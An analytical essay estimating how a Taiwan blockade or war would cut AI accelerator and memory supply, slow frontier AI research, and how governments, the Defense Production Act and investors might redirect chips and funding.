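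South Korea's supply of HBM would be much less certain in a war. Memory stacks are small and valuable enough to ship by air, so the port disruption in Bloomberg's war scenario might not stop exports. But the factories need chemicals, gases and fuel, most of which arrive by sea. If South Korea joined the fighting or came under attack, it might produce no HBM.

Losing Korean memory would make little difference to accelerator production at first. Suppose a war removed half the world's HBM. The rest would still allow 50 ÷ 90, or about 56 percent, of normal accelerator production, while packaging would allow only a few percent. Almost all Korean memory could disappear before memory limited production more than packaging did. So although Bloomberg's estimate of the GDP loss is nearly twice as large for the war as for the blockade, the first-year loss of accelerators outside China would be close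 to total in both.

The difference between a blockade and a war would appear later. After a blockade, Taiwan's packaging lines could restart with plenty of memory available. If a war destroyed those lines, the Arizona plants would have to replace them, and from 2028 they might be able to package more accelerators than there was memory for. New memory plants outside East Asia would then matter as much as new packaging plants.

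### Accelerators made in China

Chinese production wouldn't depend on Taiwan in the same way, because US export controls have already pushed Chinese designers toward the domestic foundry SMIC. SMIC's best reliable process is one to two generations behind TSMC's, according to *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026). Memory is a bigger problem for Chinese designers. The controls have also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China since December 2024. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers that month, in the last weeks before the restrictions took effect. That would be enough for 1.75 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, which use four stacks each.

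Chinese accelerator makers would therefore lose little in a blockade that they haven't already lost, although a war could cut off imported equipment and materials or bring attacks on Chinese fabs. Huawei made 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. If it maintained that output while everyone else's fell by 95 percent, it would make more than half of the world's new AI chips.

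## From missing chips to slower AI progress

Even if Huawei made most of the world's new accelerators during a blockade, China would still have a small share of the world's AI computing power. About 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in China, according to Epoch AI. If Huawei kept producing for a year while almost everyone else stopped, that share would rise to perhaps 15 percent. Nearly all AI work would run on chips installed before the crisis.

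Losing chip production stops the compute stock (the total computing power of all accelerators in use) from growing, but it doesn't remove existing computing power.

### How large the shortfall would be

The nine-month doubling time that Epoch AI reported in October 2026 means that the computing capacity added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The total stock of computing capacity is the sum of past additions, so if additions grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock ends up growing at the same rate. The stock has recently grown a little faster than additions because of the surge in 2023, and it tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

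Suppose the stock is 100 when a blockade begins and would have reached 250 a year later. If none of the 150 units of new chips arrive, the stock is still 100 at year-end, which is 60 percent below its expected level. If a share c of them is lost,

year-end shortfall = c × (250 − 100) ÷ 250 = 0.6c

The average shortfall over the year is smaller, because the new chips would have arrived gradually. With smooth growth, the stock would have averaged (250 − 100) ÷ ln 2.5, or about 164. A stock stuck at 100 does 39 percent less computing over the year. This is the right figure to compare with Bloomberg's 5.3 percent GDP loss for a blockade, since both are shortfalls in a whole year's output relative to what people expected. The percentage loss in AI computing is about seven times the percentage loss in GDP.

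The result depends on how fast the stock would otherwise have grown. The table assumes that no new chips arrive.

| Expected growth in a year | Basis | Year-end shortfall | Average over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | a slowdown | 50% | 31% |
| 2.5-fold | additions since 2024 | 60% | 39% |
| 3.3-fold | total capacity since 2022 | 70% | 48% |
| 4.6-fold | capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 78% | 58% |

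The third row uses an older trend from Epoch AI. The last row comes from Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which also measures memory and the links between chips. These matter a lot when a model works through long tasks. Raw computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same year. Newer chips have improved more in memory and links than in raw computing power, so a world without them would fall further behind in running AI agents than the raw figure suggests.

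The formula also leaves out chips that are already on their way to data centers when the blockade begins. Chips take about a quarter to install after delivery, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, so the stock in operation would keep growing for three months, to about 126. The year-end shortfall would then be 50 percent instead of 60, and the average shortfall over the year would fall to 25 percent. If unsold inventory also covered 10 to 15 percent of the first year's deliveries, the year-end shortfall would be about 40 percent.

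Retirements would widen the shortfall, but only slightly. If 5 percent of the old chips failed during the year and nobody could replace them, the stock would end at 95, which is 62 percent below 250. Owners would also have good reason to keep old chips running longer than planned.

So 60 percent is close to the worst case for the first year, and 40 percent may be more realistic. Both are far above any published estimate of GDP loss.

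### Training runs are not the main problem

A chip shortage may not stop developers from training new frontier models, because a single training run uses a fairly small part of the chips they have. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's recent disclosures, the company's chief architect Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier.

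An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak. If developers get 40 percent of that in practice, 100,000 H100s can do 10²⁶ operations in about a month. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had access to computing power equal to about 1.2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It could have completed a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month with less than a tenth of that computing power.

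Most of the remaining compute runs experiments or serves users. At OpenAI, experiments used more compute in 2024 than final training runs did. A shortage would therefore mostly mean fewer experiments, fewer users served, and no chance to train models many times larger than today's.

Outsiders might not notice a slowdown for some time. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts include three then-unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scores well above the company's best public model. If a blockade had begun that December, Anthropic could still have released better models for months.

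### How far research would slow

Better algorithms and more training compute both improve models, and researchers often multiply the two together and call the result effective compute. In a normal year, compute might grow by a factor of 2.5 and algorithms might improve by a factor of 6, so effective compute would grow by a factor of 15. If compute stands still and algorithms improve as usual, effective compute grows by a factor of 6. On a logarithmic scale, that is 66 percent of a normal year's progress, so developers end the year about four months behind.

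The sixfold figure is at the high end. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also finds faster algorithmic progress than earlier studies did, though its results are broadly consistent with theirs, while Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5-fold a year. Kaplan's view that algorithms have recently contributed more than compute fits the higher figure, and if he is right, losing new chips would do less harm. But all these rates come from a period when compute was growing very fast, so we can't infer from them how fast algorithms would improve without that growth.

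There are several guesses about how strongly research depends on compute, and neither of the two used here comes from observing a lab that ran out of chips. In the formula Tadepalli uses, software progress varies with research compute to the power 0.45. If compute were 60 percent below plan at the end of the year, research would be running at 0.4^0.45, or 66 percent, of its expected pace. Over the whole year, researchers would make about 82 percent of the usual progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast a lab should go, uses a power of one half, so four times the compute doubles the speed of research. With that power, the year-end pace would be 63 percent of what was expected.

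Whitfill and colleagues make compute more important. They assume that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute, and that new ideas may get harder to find as algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the level of algorithms, E is the compute used for experiments, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. In the long run, this makes progress proportional to the growth of compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. The evaluation organization METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. If compute stops growing, the time horizon's growth rate eventually falls toward zero.

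It would take a while to get there, though. If experimental compute stays fixed and λ is 1, the equation gives 71 percent of the usual algorithmic progress in the first year. The next table shows the resulting delay, in months, after one year without new chips.

| Algorithmic gain in a normal year | Algorithms unaffected | Compute to the power 0.45 | Whitfill's equation, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
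| 6-fold | 4.1 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| 3.5-fold | 5.1 | 6.3 | 7.1 |

So a year without new chips might set frontier AI back by four to seven months by the end of that year. The decimals aren't meaningful, but the range is narrower than you might expect given the disagreement about algorithms, because even very good algorithmic progress doesn't replace the missing training compute. A developer that had planned to quadruple its computing power would lose more. In the middle column, it would be seven or eight months behind its own plans.

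Whitfill and colleagues tested one prediction of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms and differ only in compute. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line across about four orders of magnitude, though it flattened somewhat at the top. They call this limited evidence. It supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't show how experiments affect algorithms, which matters most in a long shortage.

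They also show how delays can build up. Their forecast, which is based on OpenAI's spending plans and doesn't include a blockade, has compute growth slowing from about 2028. As a result, AI agents can complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and reach 80 percent reliability seven years later than they would have without the slowdown.

A chip shortage would slow some kinds of research more than others. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates innovations that help at any scale from those that need a lot of compute to be useful. In its experiments, the first kind improved even small models, and the paper predicts that such progress will continue when hardware is scarce. It also argues that the second kind often brings the largest capability gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives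 a hypothetical example of a method that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small training run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers could still invent such methods, but they couldn't get the gains that come from scaling them up.

### Could AI researchers replace the missing chips?

All these estimates assume that AI itself doesn't greatly speed up AI research, which may be the most doubtful assumption. If models could do research well enough, they might quickly find better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, then use those algorithms to build models that are even better at research. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly assume that this won't happen.

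*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the opposite assumption. Its model begins when AI can take over the coding in AI research and ends when AI surpasses the best human scientists in every field. For the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. This period lasts about 18 months, and the second half of the progress happens in the last three.

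The model contains no blockade, but anyone can solve its equation with compute held fixed. If compute never grows again, the journey takes about 32 months instead of 18. If compute stops growing for the first year and then resumes its earlier growth, the journey takes about 25 months. That seven-month delay is at the top of the range for models without this feedback. If the halt begins in month 15, however, the delay is only about a week, because by then the AI researchers are so fast that the journey is nearly over.

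The two models therefore give roughly the same results for the first year but different results after that. In the first model, progress fades without new chips, while in the second, AI still reaches the same level, a little over a year late. The date of the crisis also matters much more in the second model.

Recent evidence doesn't settle which is closer to the truth. METR estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues the share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more chips to test their ideas, and those chips account for part of the acceleration. If he is right, a chip shortage would slow research more than METR's figure suggests. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say it is plausible that today's base models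 are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. In that case, a blockade might come too late to cause much delay, unless the further training needed a lot of new compute.

### Moving chips from users to research

Developers could protect their research by serving fewer users, since the same accelerators can usually do both. However, the largest training runs need many chips in one place with fast connections between them.

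OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, uses 50 for research, and expects its total to grow 2.5-fold in a year. With the same split, it would then have 125 units for research. If no new chips arrive, it still has 50, which is 60 percent less than planned. If it moves half of its serving capacity to research, it has 75 units, or 40 percent less than planned. If it stops serving users entirely, it has 100 units, which is still 20 percent less than planned.

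Moving half of the serving capacity to research would still keep research on plan for about five months, and moving all of it would do so for about nine.

Moving chips to research would also be expensive. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A developer that moved chips to research would therefore have to turn away paying customers at a time when it might struggle to raise money elsewhere, although in a shortage it could charge the remaining customers more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points to safety research as another possible source of compute for capabilities research. But in the example in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, safety gets only 5 percent of a lab's compute, so taking all of it would speed up capabilities research very little.

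The leading developers could also take over chips that other companies use. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five largest developers add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 38 percent of the roughly 16 million then in operation. The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommendation systems and other workloads. Companies already give up the use of their chips when they are paid enough. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent a whole data center, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of another.

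AI companies now have less room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Because chips keep improving, computing power grows faster than spending. Anthropic and OpenAI had 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute in 2026 while the world's stock grew 2.6-fold, they would have 23 to 31 percent. To quadruple their compute again during a blockade, they would need practically every AI chip in the world.

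Epoch AI gives three reasons why AI progress wouldn't stop abruptly if spending on compute stopped growing: the stock of compute would still grow for years, chips would keep improving, and companies could still do research with the chips they have. In a blockade, only the third reason would hold for long.

### After the first year

Bloomberg estimates that a war would cost nearly twice as much GDP as a blockade. The compute shortfall after one year would still be about the same in both cases, unless the fighting reached data centers.

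The shortfall in later years depends on whether Taiwan's plants can restart within months or companies have to spend years replacing them. The table below shows three simple cases, all of which assume the stock would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold every year.

| | Shortfall after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Delay after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year lost, then production returns to its old trend | 60% | 24% | 10% | 1 month |
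| One year lost, then production restarts at its pre-crisis level | 60% | 60% | 60% | 12 months |
| Two years lost, then production restarts at its pre-crisis level | 60% | 84% | 84% | 24 months |

The first two rows describe the same blockade with different recoveries. In the first, manufacturers make as many chips in the second year as they would have made without the crisis. The lost year soon matters little, because in a fast-growing industry each year's output far exceeds all earlier output. In the second, manufacturers resume growing from their pre-crisis level and stay a year behind permanently. A real recovery would probably fall in between, because TSMC could hardly install new equipment during a blockade, but manufacturers elsewhere could keep expanding.

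The third row is fairly optimistic for a war that destroys the fabs, since production returns to its old level after two years. A single-year GDP estimate can't distinguish these cases, because they are identical until the first year ends.

The percentages for later years are less certain and probably too high. The world was already on course to spend about $1 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Epoch AI doubts that the leading developers can keep growing at their recent pace for more than a few years. If growth would have slowed anyway, losing a year of chips would leave a smaller gap.

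Capabilities might also recover faster than the compute stock. During a shortage, researchers would collect ideas that they couldn't try at full scale. Larsen and colleagues describe this effect for voluntary limits on AI training, where developers who keep improving their algorithms during a limit can catch up very quickly once it ends. The same could happen when chip deliveries resumed, though to a lesser extent if the shortage had also cut the number of small experiments, because researchers would then have fewer good ideas to scale up.

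### Published judgments of the delay

Few people have tried to estimate how much a Taiwan conflict would delay AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that a war would almost certainly slow AI progress by disrupting access to compute. The post cites one estimate that other companies would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

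These estimates differ by a factor of nine, and neither is an estimate of AI delay. The first seems too optimistic for accelerators, because a competitor that matched TSMC's technology in 20 months would still need enough fabs and packaging plants to replace TSMC's output. But if no accelerators arrived for exactly 20 months, frontier AI would be about 7 to 13 months behind by the end of that period, using the same calculation as for one year.

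The second seems much too pessimistic. Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona fab already make far better chips than anyone could in the early 2000s, and they would keep most of their equipment and engineers. Only a much wider war, or a collapse in the supply of tools and materials that these fabs depend on, would push production back that far and keep it there for 15 years.

The post is more useful on what would happen to Taiwan's expertise. Much of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in its engineers, some of whom know things that few others do. The author expects China would find it very hard to get them to cooperate after an invasion, so the main effect would be that everyone loses Taiwan's production. This matters for the recovery because fabs could survive a war undamaged and still not produce much.

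The author is much less sure whether the United States or China would end up ahead. The United States depends heavily on Taiwan, but China also relies on it for much of its compute, and the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. If both countries' fabs stopped working, the United States would still have the larger existing stock of chips.

The post also criticizes AI forecasters for rarely including a Taiwan war that starts for reasons unrelated to AI, and calls for people with more expertise to model one. Whitfill and colleagues have published a web app that turns any path of computing power into a forecast of time horizons. As a first attempt, someone could enter a path that stays flat for a year, though the forecast would depend on the app's assumption that AI can't speed up its own development without more chips.

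## How governments would redirect chips, money and researchers

In a Taiwan crisis, governments would decide who got many of the remaining chips, instead of leaving them all to the highest bidder. They would also allocate much of the money, electricity and skilled labor that AI needs. They could use this control to keep frontier AI growing through a deep recession, or to reassign its accelerators to other uses.

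### Why one activity can grow while output falls

In a market, scarce goods go to whoever pays most. A government at war ranks uses by urgency, and may send steel to a tank factory even though carmakers would have paid more for it. One activity can therefore grow while total output falls, as long as its share of the total rises fast enough:

activity ÷ planned activity = (1 − GDP loss) × (share of output in the crisis ÷ planned share)

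Suppose AI infrastructure takes 1 percent of world output, roughly its share in 2026, and a war cuts that output by 10 percent. AI spending would stay at its planned level if its share rose to 1.11 percent, and would double if its share rose to 2.2 percent. Both increases are small by the standards of wartime spending. The United States spent more than a third of its GDP on defense in 1944.

This works only for resources that AI doesn't already use up. If an activity gets a share s of some resource, giving it everything multiplies its supply by 1/s at most. Here is what that means for Epoch AI's 2025 estimates:

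| Resource | Current user | Share | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | AI accelerators | 10% | 10-fold |
| CoWoS packaging | AI accelerators | 87% | 1.15-fold |
| High-bandwidth memory | AI accelerators | 90% | 1.1-fold |
| Accelerators in operation | five largest AI developers | 38% | 2.6-fold |

In a blockade, these multiples apply only to the packaging capacity that remains, so giving all of it to AI would hardly help. A government could do far more by redirecting the accelerators already in data centers, since the leading developers don't use most of them.

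### Priority orders and allocation

The main American tool is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I of the 1950 law lets the president put defense orders ahead of other work, and Title III lets him pay companies to expand production.

Suppliers fill orders with a priority rating before unrated ones. *Subpart 11.6* of the federal purchasing rules describes two levels of rating, DO and DX, with DX orders filled first. *Part 700—Defense Priorities and Allocations System* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a company that receives a rated order to place rated orders with its own suppliers, so a rating on a server order can extend to the factory that makes the server's chips.

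The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024) explains that the rules apply to every company located in the United States, whoever owns it, but have no legal force elsewhere. Washington could give orders to TSMC in Arizona but not to SK Hynix in South Korea, whose memory it would need.

The government could use rated orders to put AI dies ahead of Apple's phone chips at the Arizona fab, but that would mostly build up a stock of dies waiting for packaging. Rated orders for construction and equipment at the unfinished Arizona packaging plants would probably help more, and might let the plants open some months sooner. However, some of the equipment comes from Japan and Europe, where rated orders aren't binding.

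AI developers would need written authorization from the Commerce Department to put priority ratings on their own orders, and the orders would have to support a program that the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security had approved. Training a commercial chatbot might not qualify.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the act lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defense. AI chips are materials, cloud computing is a service, and a data center is a facility, so on a plain reading the president could decide who uses the chips already installed. He could, for example, cap the computing power that companies spend on advertising and recommendation systems, and reserve the rest for frontier training or the military.

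The president can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government couldn't otherwise get enough of it without seriously disrupting civilian buyers. Accelerators would meet that test within weeks of a blockade. The bigger uncertainty is how courts would treat an order to hand over half a data center, because the government has barely used this power since it rationed copper and aluminum during the Korean War.

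Congress has been renewing the Act for short periods. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A* ties the Act's latest extension to a stopgap spending law that expires on December 11, 2026. Congress has extended the Act many times and is very unlikely to let it lapse during a war. A House bill would limit the use of Title I priorities to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That wouldn't hinder a president in a war over Taiwan, but it might delay action while tensions were still rising.

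### The threat against Anthropic

The US government has already threatened to use these powers on an AI developer. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported in February that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had demanded unrestricted military access to Anthropic's model. If the company refused, the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare it a "supply chain risk", or use the Act to make it tailor the model to military needs. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon eventually labeled it a supply chain risk and didn't invoke the Act.

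Rozenshtein thinks the government would have had a reasonable case for demanding the existing model without Anthropic's contractual limits, and a weaker one for making the company retrain it. By default, companies may reject rated orders for things they don't supply, and a retrained model looks like a new product. The same rule would let Intel reject an order for a type of chip packaging it doesn't offer, unless the Commerce Department instructed otherwise.

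In a Taiwan crisis, the Pentagon might simply demand that AI companies fill its orders first. Rozenshtein calls its authority to do so well established. A company that received such a rated order for access to its models might take the computing power from research to avoid turning away its best customers.

The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act on AI only to collect information, through a since-rescinded order that made AI companies report on their training runs. Nobody has yet used the Act to move chips or computing power from one AI user to another.

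The government's other uses of the Act in 2026 were for weapons and energy. In June, President Trump invoked it to rebuild weapons stocks depleted by the war with Iran, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). The memorandum quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* uses the language of the Act's section on voluntary agreements. These agreements allow competing companies to coordinate production with some protection from antitrust law. In a chip shortage, AI developers could use one to pool their accelerators, which might be quicker than fighting an allocation order in court.

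### Export bans, money and electricity

The United States could also stop chips from leaving the country. But keeping Arizona's wafers wouldn't produce accelerators without packaging plants at home. A ban on renting computing time to foreigners might free more capacity, because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and some of it serves users abroad. But allies could retaliate, and South Korea makes most of the memory and the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines.

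Emergency spending couldn't buy many accelerators. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that a new fab takes two to three years to build, and that the $52–56 billion TSMC planned to invest in 2026 would add almost nothing to that year's supply. Public money might still keep AI companies going if private investors left. The Pentagon asked for $30.4 billion under the Act for fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service, with large amounts for chemicals, critical materials and munitions. That is about 3 percent of what the world was on course to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, though Congress could approve much more in a war.

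The government has been more active on electricity. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that Trump declared transformers and transmission lines essential to national defense, and that the Energy Department offered up to $50 million toward 290 megawatts of extra transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia. That could supply fewer than 290,000 accelerators at about 1,000 watts each. But a blockade would leave few new accelerators to power. Even before any crisis, Wei's customers were telling him that chips were the bottleneck and that he needn't worry about power. Government control of electricity could more easily hurt AI than help it, because officials might cut off data centers to keep weapons plants running.

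These awards also show that governments don't rank projects by urgency alone. The same fund has paid for coal plants and a gas pipeline, and Roll Call notes that officials announced several of the projects alongside Republicans in contested races. In an election year, politicians might struggle to explain why an AI company can train a larger model when voters can't buy phones.

### If leaders think AI will decide the war

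Governments would redirect the most chips, money and researchers to frontier AI if leaders believed that the side with better AI would win. Many leaders already talk that way. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) quotes David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, warning that neither the United States nor China can risk the other gaining a decisive advantage in AI. It also describes influential proposals for an American effort modeled on the Manhattan Project.

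Such a project could speed up one developer even if no new chips arrived. If about 72 percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 were in the United States, the country had about 11.5 million. Half of that is 5.8 million, almost five times what Anthropic had. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year would need more than a year to expand that much. The government could in principle reassign that many chips in a day, but they sit in many data centers, which would limit the largest training runs.

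The project's extra compute would come from other users, and total compute would still fall below its expected path. But frontier AI depends on the best-equipped developers, and one of them could end up with more compute than it had planned for, even if the shortage stopped total compute from growing.

Governments that believe AI is decisive would also target its infrastructure. Stratechery argues that if the United States alone had AI that gave it unassailable military superiority, China's best move would be to destroy TSMC. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* expects secret state projects and attacks on fabs and data centers if leaders come to take advanced AI seriously during a war. It adds that the two countries might sabotage each other enough to delay advanced AI significantly.

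The same post gives a reason to doubt that governments would prioritize AI. War could start over Taiwan's political status, before either government regards advanced AI as decisive. Washington might then treat accelerators like any other scarce industrial good. It might even accept a peace deal that gave China access to TSMC's technology, if American leaders didn't think the technology was worth much.

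### How a war could displace frontier work

Armies at war mostly want things that work now. The US military already uses frontier models, and Axios reports that Claude played a part in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In a war with China, commanders would want such models to read intelligence, plan operations and find software flaws around the clock. This work would use accelerators without training better models.

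Research might slow only moderately. If the military took a fifth of a developer's research compute, software progress would run at 0.8^0.45, or 90 percent, of its former pace under the formula Tadepalli uses. The military would have to take most of the developer's research compute to slow progress as much as a year without new chips would.

Losing researchers could be worse. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, found in 2022 data that researchers with a first degree from China made up 38 percent of the top AI talent at US institutions, slightly more than those with a first degree from the US. Many are now US citizens or permanent residents, but a government at war with China might bar even some of these from sensitive work. If a developer lost 38 percent of its research labor, progress would fall to 0.62^0.55, or 77 percent, of its former pace by the same formula. If its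 research compute were also 60 percent below plan, progress would fall to about half the planned rate. The formula treats all researchers as interchangeable, so it probably understates the harm from losing a team's leaders. Drafting researchers into other military projects would have a similar effect.

Weapons would compete with AI mainly for money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarizes a bill of nearly $1.1 trillion that includes $47.2 billion for munitions, mostly for large multiyear contracts for nine types of missile. The committee's staff wrote for peacetime with China. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* warns of thin munitions stocks and limited industrial capacity, and puts the budget at 3.22 percent of GDP. Each extra percentage point of GDP would add about $330 billion a year, and in a war the first few points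 would surely go to missiles, ships and drones. These need far fewer advanced chips than AI does, so a weapons program could deplete AI's funding without taking its accelerators.

Whether governments would prioritize running existing models or developing better ones probably depends on how long leaders expect the fighting to last. In a war of a few months, a model that takes a year to develop would arrive too late, so running existing models would come first. A long blockade or a standoff after a ceasefire would give leaders more reason to invest in better models.

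### The Europeans' missing chips

Leonard describes an exercise that showed European officials how allies might divide a shortage if Taiwan's chip exports were cut in half. The Europeans were confident that their economies would cope. Delegates representing Taipei and Washington then told them that the United States would get all the chips, because Taiwan depends entirely on it for military support.

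The delegates' reasoning is sensible, though the account comes from unnamed people and the delegates may have been trying to frighten Europe into preparing. Their reasoning also changes the result for AI. Suppose Taiwan normally exports 100 accelerators, 72 of them to the United States. If exports fall to 50 and every buyer takes the same cut, the United States gets 36. If it takes all 50, its supply falls by only 31 percent and other buyers get none.

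World supply falls by half in both cases, and world GDP might fall by about the same amount in each. Frontier AI would be much better off in the second case, because most leading developers are American. A crisis could ruin a European developer while barely affecting its American competitors.

Bloomberg's economists don't model this kind of favoritism in their February 2026 estimates, because they apply the same cuts to chip-using industries everywhere outside China. The newer figures that Leonard reports vary within Europe, with losses of 6.5 percent of GDP in France, 7 percent in Spain and 8.8 percent in Italy, all well below Germany's. But Germany's loss is larger because of what its industry needs, not because of whom Taiwan would choose to supply.

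European companies couldn't easily buy from chip plants in Arizona instead. Foreign buyers may place rated orders with American suppliers only with case-by-case approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security. In a full blockade, there would be hardly any Taiwanese exports to claim.

### What China would protect

China's published plans put chipmaking and the everyday use of AI ahead of a race to build the most capable model. In August 2025, its State Council issued guidelines for an "AI Plus" program, which aims for more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The guidelines list better base models and coordinated computing power as ways to support this goal. Two months later, the Communist Party's recommendations for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in technologies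 including chips, machine tools and basic software.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick read China's approach similarly. They think Beijing may be betting that talk of human-level AI is overblown, and they describe its focus on applications such as robotics. The Chinese military is also building AI into autonomous systems and battlefield simulations. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick caution that outsiders can't easily tell what China's top leaders believe, and that rapid American progress could change those beliefs.

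If these priorities held in a war, Chinese fabs would probably serve weapons, essential industry and domestic chipmaking first, and many of Huawei's accelerators would run existing models for factories and the army. China's 2010 National Defense Mobilization Law allows the state to requisition civilian equipment and facilities. Developers such as DeepSeek, which has already delayed a model because it lacked compute, could have even less of it while Chinese chip production continued. The government could instead concentrate everything on one frontier project, but China would start with only about a tenth of the world's AI compute.

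### Two earlier crash programs

The best-known American example of redirected research is the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which organized wartime work on radar, penicillin and the early atomic bomb project. OSRD spent more than half a billion dollars on over 2,000 contracts, about 0.05 percent of US output from 1940 to 1945. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat find that this spending helped create technology clusters across the country, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s.

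The program also shows how far a government can divert resources from other uses. American factories made more than 3 million cars in 1941 and almost none in 1943. Physicists left their own research to work on radar, and MIT's Radiation Laboratory grew to nearly 4,000 people. OSRD favored work that could help win the current war, so applied science flourished while basic science suffered. Frontier AI could gain or lose resources under a similar policy, depending on whether the government thought it would help win the war.

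But real US GDP grew by about 75 percent between 1940 and 1944, partly because around 15 percent of workers had been unemployed at the start. OSRD is therefore good evidence that states can redirect research, but not that they can do so in a slump.

A fall in GDP doesn't have to slow a field that the state has decided to protect. US GDP fell by about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and by about 2 percent over 2020 as a whole, yet vaccine development sped up greatly. The government launched Operation Warp Speed, its program to develop COVID-19 vaccines, in May 2020, when the economy was near its low point. The program's budget grew to about $18 billion, less than 0.1 percent of GDP. It paid companies to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew which ones would work, and regulators authorized the first in December, seven months after the launch.

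The government also gave vaccine contracts priority under the Defense Production Act, which delayed other products. In December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics announced that Tepezza, its drug for thyroid eye disease, would be in short supply because its contract manufacturer had to prioritize vaccines. A priority order for military AI under the same Act could similarly delay an AI developer's training run.

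Even with that help, production ran far behind plan. The program had aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021 but had distributed about 12 million by the end of December. Americans had received 300 million doses by June 2021.

That recovery took half a year because vaccine makers could convert existing plants and manufacture in several countries. Accelerator makers would have no comparable plants to convert, and a new fab funded on the first day of a blockade would produce its first chips in the third year. OSRD ran long enough to benefit from that kind of investment, while Warp Speed didn't need to wait for it. In the first year of a blockade, an AI program would have to work mainly with accelerators that somebody already owned.

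## How investors would change AI funding

The companies that own today's accelerators need investors' money to buy more, and investors could withdraw it within days of a crisis. Share prices would fall first. Borrowing and selling new shares would then cost companies more, and some would cut their spending on data centers and accelerators. Developers that run at a loss would struggle to raise money at all.

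### From share prices to data center orders

A company that sells new shares after a fall gets less for each one, so its owners have to give up more of the company to raise the same amount:

new investors' share = money raised ÷ (company's value before the sale + money raised)

Park, writing for the news site Forkast, puts Anthropic's 2026 valuation at $965 billion. If Anthropic raised $50 billion at that valuation, its existing owners would give up 4.9 percent of the company. If the valuation fell by 60 percent first, they would give up 11.5 percent.

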